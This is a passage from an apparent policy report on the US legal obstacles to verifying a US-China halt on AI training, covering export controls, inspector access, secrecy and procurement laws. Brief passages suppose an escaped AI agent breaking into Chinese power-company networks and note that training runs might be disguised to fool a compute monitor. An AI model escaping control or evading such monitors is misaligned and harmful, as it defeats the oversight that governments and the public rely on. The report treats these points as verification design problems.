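She would have more trouble if the program were firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. Good monitoring may need firmware, because someone who controls the machine can deceive an ordinary program. Unpublished firmware can reveal a lot about the hardware, and software for developing or producing advanced chips needs a licence for export to China. If the program fails on a Chinese chip after delivery, the two engineers will exchange messages about why, and her explanations might contain controlled technology even if the program did not.

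Finally, she must ask whether the data centre does work for China's armed forces. If it does, the rules on military use may require a licence for software that otherwise wouldn't need one. A halt agreement that left military data centres unmonitored would have an obvious gap, so Commerce would have to license this kind of transfer or write an exception for it.

### Model weights and rented computing power

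The regulations no longer contain a specific control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to run. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), for unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It removed the weight control on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) report.

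Unpublished weights still seem to be subject to the general rules, so a company could not send them to an organisation on the Entity List without a licence. But an inspector from an ordinary Chinese ministry could apparently receive a frontier model's weights more easily than the design of the chips that trained it. A company would have strong commercial reasons to refuse to share its weights. If Congress or Commerce brought back a control on weights, the control would need to allow for inspectors who repeat part of a training run, because they may need the weights from an intermediate stage.

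The November rule also restricts renting out chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

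Inspectors would seldom need that many chips to repeat part of a training run, but a joint laboratory in a neutral country could still have licensing problems. Since 2023, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes guidance confirming that this includes such entities' foreign subsidiaries. Holland & Knight report that Commerce now also applies the phrase when a Chinese organisation is the indirect buyer or uses more than half the computing power remotely. If a Chinese inspection agency were the main user of a test laboratory in Geneva, the laboratory would probably need a licence for its chips.

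The November rule could also make declarations more reliable. Exporters must find out what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. Commerce will presumably learn more about where Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power, which American inspectors would want to know under a halt.

It is unclear whether Commerce has the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The department had also asked Congress for a new law on the subject. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*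 (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so the same officials could presumably have the rule changed as part of a deal.

### What Americans may do in China

Some restrictions apply to what Americans do, even when no American technology is involved. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which began to require a licence for US persons who "support" the development or production of certain chips in China. Support includes shipping or servicing equipment for a factory that makes advanced chips, or arranging for someone else to do so.

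Working for the government does not by itself exempt federal officials from the restriction. The University of Pittsburgh's guidance includes parts of the US government in its definition of a US person. Inspectors could still lawfully count chips in a data centre in Guizhou, because that does not support chip production. The risk of breaking the law is greater in a factory, where Scher and colleagues want inspectors to track new chips as they leave the production line. Counting chips there would also be lawful, but an American who knows chipmaking well enough to spot false records could also help the plant manager fix a faulty machine, which could be a crime without a licence.

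Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, Commerce already sends export control officers to Chinese buyers to confirm that American goods are there and are being used as promised. China's commerce ministry arranges the visits, and in the past it often delayed them. In October 2022 Commerce announced that if a foreign government blocked a check, Commerce would put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade harder, and then on the Entity List. Checks became easier to arrange, and in August 2023 Commerce took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List. These visits are announced and cover only imports that the buyer wants to keep receiving, so they are much less demanding than inspections under a halt would be. But they show that American officials can inspect Chinese premises without breaking American law.

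A second restriction covers help for foreign intelligence services. The 2018 Act lets Commerce control help for military intelligence services, and the resulting ban covers almost any service or employment that would benefit them. In 2022 Congress extended the authority to civilian security and intelligence services. Commerce proposed rules to implement the extension in July 2024 but has not made them final. The News International's *US lawmakers urge Trump to bar Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a bipartisan group led by Senators Ron Wyden and John Cornyn complained about the delay in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They said foreign intelligence agencies could still legally hire American consultants and buy advanced American surveillance, cyber and AI technology.

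The senators have a good case, but the rules they want could restrict American help in verifying a halt. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to search for undeclared chips, and in China this might fall to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian service. An American contractor who taught its staff how to recognise a hidden training run would be helping Chinese intelligence, while an inspector who only showed his credentials to a security officer at the gate would not. Joint training sessions and shared investigations are less clear. Commerce would need to explicitly permit them, since few contractors would risk prison on their own reading of "support".

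### The exception for governments and inspection bodies

The Commerce Department's export regulations already include an exception for arms inspectors. License Exception GOV, in section 740.11, lets exporters send items to certain governments and international bodies without an individual licence. It covers the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart, Euratom, when they check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It also covers US government agencies, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons when it carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

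If Commerce sent its own officials to China with laptops, power sensors and a server for repeating part of a training run, it could probably rely on the part of this exception for US agencies, as long as the equipment was only for the agency's use. Leaving the equipment in a Chinese building would cause more difficulty. The Americans could seal the devices and keep legal ownership, but Chinese staff would have months to study them.

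The exception would not cover a new AI inspectorate. Its nuclear and chemical parts are tied to the existing international inspection bodies and their current duties, so the International Atomic Energy Agency could not use its part to monitor AI chips even if both countries asked it to. The Commerce Department has also generally excluded advanced AI chips bound for China from those parts. The part for cooperating governments covers US allies, not China.

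Commerce could add a paragraph for AI inspections fairly quickly, and could copy the chemical weapons text, which allows the inspectorate to receive equipment for official inspection and verification. The drafting would be harder than in the chemical case, where an inspector's tools, such as a gas analyser, do not help anyone make nerve agent. An AI inspector's tools may include items that the controls exist to keep from China, such as a server full of H100s, which can train a model. Commerce would probably want to limit how many chips inspectors could bring and require them to take the chips home.

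### Classified information, company secrets and personal data

Even with an export licence, an official may still be barred from disclosing what she knows. Three other sets of rules would affect declarations and incident notices, which contain little "technology" but many facts that someone wants to keep secret.

The government classifies information when its disclosure could damage national security. A federal employee who passes classified information to a foreign government's representative commits a crime unless the President or the head of the employee's agency has authorised it. The President can also declassify most information himself, though Congress has written separate rules for nuclear weapons secrets.

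Secrecy rules could make it hard for the United States to declare its chips to China. Even the number and location of chips used for intelligence or military work may be secret. A list of the other chips could also be classified, because Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. The address of one commercial data centre may be public, but a full list with the number of chips at each site would help China's armed forces choose targets. To make the declaration, the United States would have to give China a list that it might refuse to show its own citizens.

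An incident notice might reveal an intelligence source. Suppose American intelligence learns that an escaped AI agent has entered a power company's computers in Shanghai by listening to a Chinese network. Warning China might reveal the eavesdropping. Intelligence agencies often deal with this problem by writing a short version of a report that leaves out the source, and the two governments could agree on a form for such notices in advance. Obama's order also lets an agency head disclose classified information to otherwise ineligible people when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life. This exception would cover an attack on a hospital but perhaps not one on a bank.

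The second set of rules protects companies. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information they obtained through their work, unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the official's job. If the Commerce Department required Microsoft and Google to report how many chips they had, officials would need legal authority to give the figures to Beijing as well as to collect them.

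In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency regulation can provide this authority, but only if Congress has given the agency power to make rules of that kind. An internal instruction is not enough. The 2018 Act allows Commerce to release information it gathers under the Act, such as licence applications, when the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. That provision might cover information about exported chips, but not about the much larger number that American companies have bought at home.

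A company can also consent to disclosure, and the government might make consent a condition of running a large AI data centre. Alternatively, the government might declare only national totals. These reveal less, but they protect companies poorly when a handful own most of the chips, since a well-informed reader could estimate each company's share. They are also of little use to inspectors, who need to know which building to visit.

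The Act would mainly limit the technical detail in incident notices. Commerce could tell Beijing that an AI agent had broken into a Chinese network, but it might need the developer's consent to describe the model or the safeguards that failed. The Act binds only officials, so the developer could itself send that information to China, subject to export law. Export controls on technology for hacking tools do not apply to information that people exchange to respond to a cyber incident, if they send it to those responsible for fixing the damage.

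The third set of rules concerns personal data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transactions that give China, or people linked to it, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The thresholds vary by type of data. The rule covers precise location data on more than 1,000 devices, for example, and ordinary identifiers, such as device numbers linked to names, for more than 100,000 people. It applies even if the data is encrypted or the names are removed. It bans some transactions and allows others with security measures.

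The rule has little bearing on a declaration of chips but matters more for network taps. A tap on a commercial AI service could collect the questions of millions of users, including their health and financial details. If an American company hired a Chinese firm to maintain the taps, it would at least have to keep that firm away from the data. The rule exempts the official business of the US government, as well as transactions that federal law or certain international agreements require or authorise. An official who included some victims' internet addresses in an urgent warning would therefore face little legal risk under the rule. The two governments could reduce the problem further by designing taps that record only the volume and timing of traffic, though these might be easier to fool.

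### Chip bills before Congress

Congress may soon remove parts of the export rules from the President's control. On 3 December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include three chip bills in the final version of this year's NDAA, according to people who spoke to Eastland. They are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which would further limit sales of chipmaking machines to China. Congress had not yet voted on the final text, and bills can be dropped late, as the GAIN AI Act was last year. That act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before Chinese ones, which would have had little effect on verification. The Senate passed it in October 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reported, but negotiators removed it after lobbying by Nvidia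 with White House support.

Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, now backs the AI OVERWATCH Act. For at least 18 months, it would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. An earlier version had a two-year ban, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Supporters want to keep the best chips from China while the American lead lasts, and to give Congress a say in decisions that the executive branch has made alone.

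The AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly limit what the President could offer China in negotiations over a halt. He could no longer offer Blackwell chips in return for inspections, unless the final text lets him waive the ban. Many members of Congress would consider that an advantage, since they doubt that China would keep its side of the deal. The ban might also stop American inspectors from bringing a Blackwell server to China to repeat a training run on the same hardware. A short exemption for equipment that stays in the US government's possession would fix this without allowing sales.

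The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority over cloud access to chips, which the 2018 Act does not expressly mention. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A Senate version has proceeded separately, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation as still moving through Congress at the end of July. The House bill was not among the three bills cleared for the NDAA, but Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act has provisions on the same subject.

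A law on remote access would make the November rule harder to challenge in court. It could also affect inspectors who worked remotely. If Chinese officials in Beijing logged in to an American data centre to run test calculations on its chips, they would be using controlled hardware remotely, and Commerce could require a licence. The House bill covers only uses that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Commerce could reasonably decide that a few minutes of test calculations posed no such risk. Reading a power sensor over the internet would probably not count as using the chips.

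The Chip Security Act is the bill most likely to help verification. To catch smugglers, it would direct Commerce to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some way to report their location or let the owner's stock be monitored. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. A version that Huizenga (2026), a Michigan Republican, proposed for the House defence bill would begin with a study of mechanisms that could reliably verify whether anyone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

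One such mechanism uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and probably less than 1,000 because light travels more slowly in optical fibre. Replies to several servers in different cities narrow the area further. The method could show, without an inspector's visit, that a chip declared in Texas had not gone to Shenzhen. It cannot prove which building a chip is in, and it fails if someone extracts the key.

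Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. But Eastland reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. This weakens the objection, although it is easier to provide software that cooperative customers install than a chip that resists a hostile owner.

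A halt would need more than the Chip Security Act requires. The Act applies only to exports, so chips in American data centres would not have to report their location, and it cannot bind Huawei or other Chinese chipmakers. A chip's location also doesn't show what it is computing. China is suspicious of location tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had a tracking function or a "back door", and Nvidia denied that it had either. China might accept location reports if chips in the United States sent them too and Chinese engineers could examine the mechanism. American engineers would need an export licence to explain to them any unpublished part of the design that the Commerce Department controls.

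## Limits on contact with China's military and access to weapons laboratories

Some of the computers that a halt agreement would have to cover belong to the armed forces or to the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Congress restricted Chinese access to both in October 1999, in the NDAA for fiscal 2000, a few months after a House committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. The restriction on military contacts has changed little since, but Congress has made the one on laboratory visits much stricter.

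### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of that act applies to contacts between the American armed forces and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy and air force as well as its army. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense may not authorise a contact that would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve subjects:

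- force projection (sending and supplying forces far from home)
- nuclear operations
- advanced combined-arms and joint combat operations
- advanced logistics
- chemical and biological defence, and other capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction
- surveillance and reconnaissance
- joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare
- military space operations
- arms sales and transfers of military technology
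- classified or restricted information
- access to a Defense Department laboratory
- other advanced capabilities of the armed forces

The last item could cover almost any military use of AI. But Congress did not define "inappropriate", so the Secretary has to. He can lawfully approve a meeting on a listed subject if he decides that it is appropriate for the visitors to learn what they will be told, or that the meeting creates no risk. This is a looser test than the Wolf Amendment's finding of "no risk".

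Section 1201 has no waiver, and its only exception covers search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and exercises. When the Chinese navy joined RIMPAC, a large American-led exercise near Hawaii, in 2014 and 2016, planners had to keep its ships out of the more advanced combat drills.

The original law also required the Secretary to certify each year whether any contact had broken the rule. Congress has since removed the reporting duties from section 1201. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2010 NDAA moved the report on military contacts into the Pentagon's yearly report on China's armed forces and called for a strategy for such contacts. Because the report is yearly, Congress can learn of a meeting months after it happens.

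Chinese officers have long resented the law. Zhou (2015), writing from a post at a PLA academy, argues in *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* that it has done more lasting damage to relations between the two militaries than anything else. This is probably an exaggeration, since political crises have interrupted contacts more often than legal restrictions have. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, recounts that Washington suspended contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989 and resumed them in 1993, well before Congress enacted section 1201. In August 2022, Beijing cut off several military channels after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan.

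### Chinese officers at a military data centre

Suppose a halt agreement covers military computing, and a PLA colonel comes to count the chips in a Defense Department data centre. If the building processes satellite images, her visit would bring her into contact with surveillance work. If it belongs to a research laboratory, she would be entering a site on the list. Neither fact would automatically rule out the visit. The Secretary could approve it if his staff had covered the screens and moved secret work to other machines, and he would have a stronger case for doing so if a signed agreement required the inspection.

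Letting an inspector find out what the chips are computing would be much harder. At a commercial site, she might check a declared job by repeating part of it. At a military site, the job might be training a model to pick out targets, and she could not check it without learning something about how the model works.

Section 1201 covers only "representatives" of the PLA, so Beijing could send civilians instead, though the word could include some civilian scientists. Hecker (2026) notes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons, reports to a department of the PLA. A CAEP physicist would probably count as a representative, and some of the Chinese experts best qualified to inspect large computers may work for similar organisations.

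Talks on military AI raise fewer problems when they stay general. After the November understanding that humans should be involved in starting major military operations, officers from both countries could compare their published policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But to convince the Chinese that a person controls a particular weapon, an American officer would have to explain how it selects targets and when its operator can stop it. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A serious discussion of how each side ensures this would expose some "nuclear operations". The Secretary could allow the discussion, but he would have to defend to a sceptical Congress his view that it was appropriate.

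### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

American and Chinese weapons scientists have worked together on verification before. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, dates the contacts to 1978, when Los Alamos hosted a delegation that included Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University. Yang had close ties to China's weapons programme, which few people knew about even in China. He later arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to be the first Westerner to see the Lop Nur nuclear test site.

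Yang invited another American group to Lop Nur in 1990. Three of its five members worked in or with American intelligence, and the Chinese knew this. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what the visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese test explosions.

In February 1994 Chinese weapons scientists toured Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons. The Energy Department turned down their request to see the Nevada test site. Hecker went to China the next month, worried that its nuclear materials might be as poorly guarded as those of the collapsing Soviet Union, and then proposed a formal programme. The State Department approved it by letter in July. In October Hecker and four colleagues visited CAEP's main site in Sichuan. He learned much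 later that CAEP had exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week.

The Chinese hoped to work on physics, computing and the safety of warheads. The US government allowed only work on nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and set up a committee of officials from six agencies, including OSTP, to supervise every contact. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. Scientists worked on export controls, monitoring equipment and ways to verify agreements. In June 1998 they gave a week-long demonstration in Beijing of how to combine such technologies into one system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost its direct ties with Chinese weapons scientists because of the supervision.

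### The Cox Report and the replies to it

According to the Arms Control Association, the House committee that ended this work was created in July 1998 to investigate two American space companies accused of helping China improve its missiles. Under its chairman, Christopher Cox, it later examined the weapons laboratories as well. Its public report of May 1999 said that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, which submarine missiles carry. In passages reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the report predicted that China could begin mass-producing small thermonuclear warheads within a decade, and sooner if it obtained American test data and computer models.

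The best evidence of espionage came from a Chinese man who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995 with detailed information about the W88 warhead. A US government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained warhead secrets by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on China's deployed weapons. The Chinese government denied stealing any secrets.

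The theft therefore seems well established, but the role of the exchanges does not. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) describes allegations that China was using them to collect classified weapons information. Marco Di Capua, who worked on arms control at Livermore, replied for the participants in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999). He said the programme had only just begun to benefit national security and called its suspension a setback for arms control. He also contributed to a Stanford assessment by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), which found errors of fact and unwarranted conclusions in the committee's work.

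The W88 information cannot have leaked through the workshops, because it surfaced in 1995, a year before the first one. However, Chinese scientists had been visiting the laboratories since 1978, and the dates do not rule out a leak through those visits.

In 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, with moving large amounts of restricted data to an unsecured computer, but not with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says nobody has ever proved the claims of Chinese spying at the laboratory.

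Hecker believes the Chinese cared less about particular weapon designs than about how American laboratories recruit people and do research, and that CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Critics could therefore argue that lawful visits helped China's weapons programme in a way that no secrecy rule could have prevented. Hecker thinks China would have modernised anyway, and that the United States lost a rare view of the programme when the visits stopped. Chinese inspectors who worked beside American AI engineers for years would pick up the same kind of knowledge, so negotiators would have to decide whether what Americans would learn in China would be worth as much.

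After the Cox Report, the US government discouraged contacts and China broke them off. In early 2004 the Chinese offered to resume them if a senior American official wrote that the past work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the agency that oversees the American weapons laboratories, could get his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The wording mattered to CAEP because the Cox Report had embarrassed its scientists at home, where people now believed that the scientists owed their achievements to theft.

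Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered better. *Technical cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes continuing work under an agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker says CAEP benefited through its contacts with these institutes, but that Americans cannot tell how much. A halt agreement could face the same problem if China opened its commercial data centres but kept its military ones closed.

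### Who may enter the laboratories now

During the 1999 scandal, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted a "tourniquet" on foreign visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Don't Let Furor From Cox Report Undermine U.S.-Russian Cooperation*. Congress chose background checks and a temporary moratorium. Congress went further in the fiscal 2025 NDAA. The Biden administration had objected that the laboratories already screened visitors for threats, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024).

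The ban took effect on 15 April 2025, and its current text is in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*. It applies to citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. They may not enter non-public areas that directly support the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, at three kinds of site:

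- the national security laboratories, which are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, and Sandia's sites in New Mexico and California
- the weapons production facilities, which an older definition in the U.S. Code's *50 USC 2471* lists as the Kansas City, Pantex and Y-12 plants, the tritium operations at Savannah River and the Nevada test site
- sites that directly support nuclear propulsion for the navy

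The ban does not cover every building at a laboratory. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that officials may divide a facility used for both weapons work and basic research, such as Livermore's National Ignition Facility, and restrict only the weapons side. American citizens and permanent residents may enter regardless of any other nationality they hold.

The Secretary of Energy can waive the ban for a particular person by certifying four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visit:

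1. Admitting the person is in the national security interest of the United States.
2. The person will see no classified or restricted data.
3. The department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks.
4. A background review found no previously unreported ties to a covered country's military or intelligence services.

The fourth condition would not exclude a PLA officer who had declared her rank. The 30-day wait would rule out short-notice inspections by people whose names were new to the department, but the Secretary could probably clear a list of inspectors in advance and let Beijing choose from it. Inspectors from third countries could avoid the ban as long as they were not acting as agents of China.

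A separate exception covers people who take part in exchanging information on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or another legally binding agreement. Officials generally use "nonproliferation" for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so an agreement on AI probably would not qualify. A non-binding political understanding would not qualify, whatever its subject.

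The spending act of January 2026 added a second restriction. Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026) reports that the act bars Chinese and Russian citizens from nuclear weapons production facilities and stops the Energy Department from giving financial assistance to any "foreign entity of concern". The visitor ban is narrower than the NDAA's because it leaves out the laboratories. But it is a condition on funding, so an NDAA waiver would not remove it. The Energy Department would need to find an exception in the spending act before letting a Chinese inspector into Pantex.

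Supporters of tighter rules also have recent evidence. About three weeks before the House passed that act, two of its committees reported that researchers with Energy Department funding had worked with Chinese state laboratories and universities that serve the PLA, according to 自由時報. This supports checking research partners more carefully, but it is less relevant to escorted visitors, who see what their hosts choose to show them.

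Some senators want to keep Chinese nationals out of many more sites. The *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, introduced by Tom Cotton and five colleagues, would stop all of the Energy Department's national laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals, including Chinese ones. These laboratories include Oak Ridge and Argonne, which do mainly civilian research and have some of the largest public supercomputers in the country.

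### Nuclear weapons secrets

The waiver refers to "restricted data" because nuclear weapons information has its own secrecy law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary classified information becomes secret when an official decides it should be. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that go into them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from it.

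The President cannot simply declassify Restricted Data as he can most other secrets, because the Act sets a procedure for the Energy Department to do so and gives the Defense Department a say when the data concerns military use. Anyone who gives the data to another country to help that country can go to prison for life. Since 1994, however, the Act has let the President share Restricted Data with another country when necessary to verify a treaty, under an agreement that goes to Congress for review. Congress wrote this provision with warheads in mind, and it might not cover a treaty on AI.

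The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* (2025) bars the International Atomic Energy Agency from inspecting a weapons laboratory or production facility until the Secretary of Energy certifies to Congress that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data. The section covers only that agency, so it would not bind a new AI inspectorate, but Congress would very likely ask for the same certification.

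These rules could also affect AI safety work outside the weapons laboratories. The developer Anthropic has worked with the NNSA since 2024 to test whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If a model produced a useful detail of a bomb's design, the Act could make that output Restricted Data, even if the model had used only public sources. The courts have never settled whether the government can enforce this against private people who work out such facts independently. American officials could use the incident channel to tell Beijing that a model had become dangerous in this way, but they probably could not share the output itself. For the same reason, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent announced in November would have to leave out the most revealing nuclear tests.

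### The laboratories' computers and experience

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, was the world's fastest when it came into service in late 2024. It has more than 40,000 AMD chips, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100 at the arithmetic used to train AI. At a third of its top speed, it could in less than a day perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. China would be unlikely to accept an agreement that did not cover it.

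But the NNSA uses El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States has not tested by explosion since 1992. An inspector who could read its programs would see Restricted Data almost everywhere. Inspectors might avoid this by measuring the kind of arithmetic the chips are doing, since weapon simulations usually need much more precise numbers than AI training does. The measuring device would have to sit inside a classified machine and report only whether the pattern looked like training. Someone might find a way to disguise training as a weapon simulation, so engineers would need to test the method against people trying to defeat it.

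Few other American institutions have worked as long as the weapons laboratories on ways to prove something to a rival without revealing secrets. After the Cold War, their engineers worked with Russian colleagues on detectors that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the weapon it came from. The detector kept its readings secret behind what the engineers called an information barrier and showed the inspector only a red or green light. Los Alamos also developed many of the methods that international inspectors use to measure nuclear material without opening or damaging it.

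The access laws don't stop laboratory staff from sharing this experience elsewhere, as long as they disclose no secrets and get any export licence they need. After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he kept meeting CAEP's scientists, and for years they held workshops at Stanford's centre in Beijing. American and Chinese engineers could test an information barrier for AI in the same way, on ordinary chips at a university, before anyone asked to install one at Livermore.

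## Purchase bans and monitoring equipment

Even if both governments accept a monitoring device, several federal purchasing laws may apply to buying and installing it if it contains Chinese parts. Congress wrote these laws to keep Chinese equipment out of government systems, and none has an exception for arms-control inspections.

Some of these laws stop an agency from buying a particular product. An agency that can't buy Huawei routers, for example, can still buy from a company that uses them in its own offices. Other laws stop the agency from contracting with anyone who uses the product, so it can't buy even office chairs from that company. Bans on contracting with users matter more for a halt, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services to the government and own many of the data centres that inspectors would want to monitor.

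### Telecommunications and video equipment

Section 889 of the fiscal 2019 National Defense Authorization Act contains two bans. Since 13 August 2019, federal agencies may not buy systems that depend on telecommunications or video surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Since 13 August 2020, they also may not contract with a company that uses such equipment as a "substantial or essential component" of any system, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs (2020). The second ban applies even if the company never uses the equipment for government work.

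The Secretary of Defense can extend the purchase ban to equipment from any firm he "reasonably believes" to be connected to the Chinese government, according to the law firm Wiley's *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA*. A company that Beijing trusted to build monitoring equipment would very likely fit that description.

The section exempts equipment that cannot route users' data or read the packets that carry it. A power sensor would therefore probably be lawful even if Huawei made it, but a network tap has to read packets to work, so the exemption would not cover it.

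Agency heads could waive section 889 for individual companies until August 2022. Now only the Director of National Intelligence can grant a waiver, by finding that it is in the national security interest. In August 2020 the director, John Ratcliffe, gave the Defense Department about seven extra weeks to deal with contractors that supplied low-risk goods such as food and clothing, according to the Security Industry Association's *New Compliance Deadline for Sec. 889 (a)(1)(B)* (2020). A waiver for a device that reads data-centre traffic would be much harder to justify.

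### Chinese chips

From 23 December 2027, Section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 NDAA bars federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include chips from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, or from the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. The Secretaries of Commerce and Defense can extend the ban to other firms with ties to the Chinese government.

For critical systems, mainly those used for national security, agencies also may not buy a product that merely uses another product containing such a chip. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposed rule from the agencies that write the government's purchasing regulations, gives the example of a ground station that controls a drone containing a banned chip.

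For several years it was unclear whether section 5949 also covered chips that contractors use in their own business, as National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* notes. Under the proposed rule, a bidder would certify only what it will supply to the government, so a cloud company could keep CXMT memory in machines that serve other customers. But the rule also covers information technology services, and a cloud service sold to an agency arguably includes every chip in the servers behind it.

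Agencies may keep equipment they bought before the deadline, and the proposed rule gives them another year for commercial products that have no alternative source. An agency head can waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no affordable substitute exists and the waiver would not endanger critical national security interests. The Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence can also waive it for any agency by finding that a waiver serves those interests. The Secretaries of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security can do the same after consulting either of those officials. A President who had signed a halt agreement could presumably get such a finding from his own officials.

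### The list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the fiscal 2021 NDAA requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The Department of Defense (2026) published the current list in June. It has nearly 200 names, and the new ones include Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The list had few direct consequences at first, but Congress has since tied several restrictions to it. One bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that hire a listed firm's lobbyists, as described in WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

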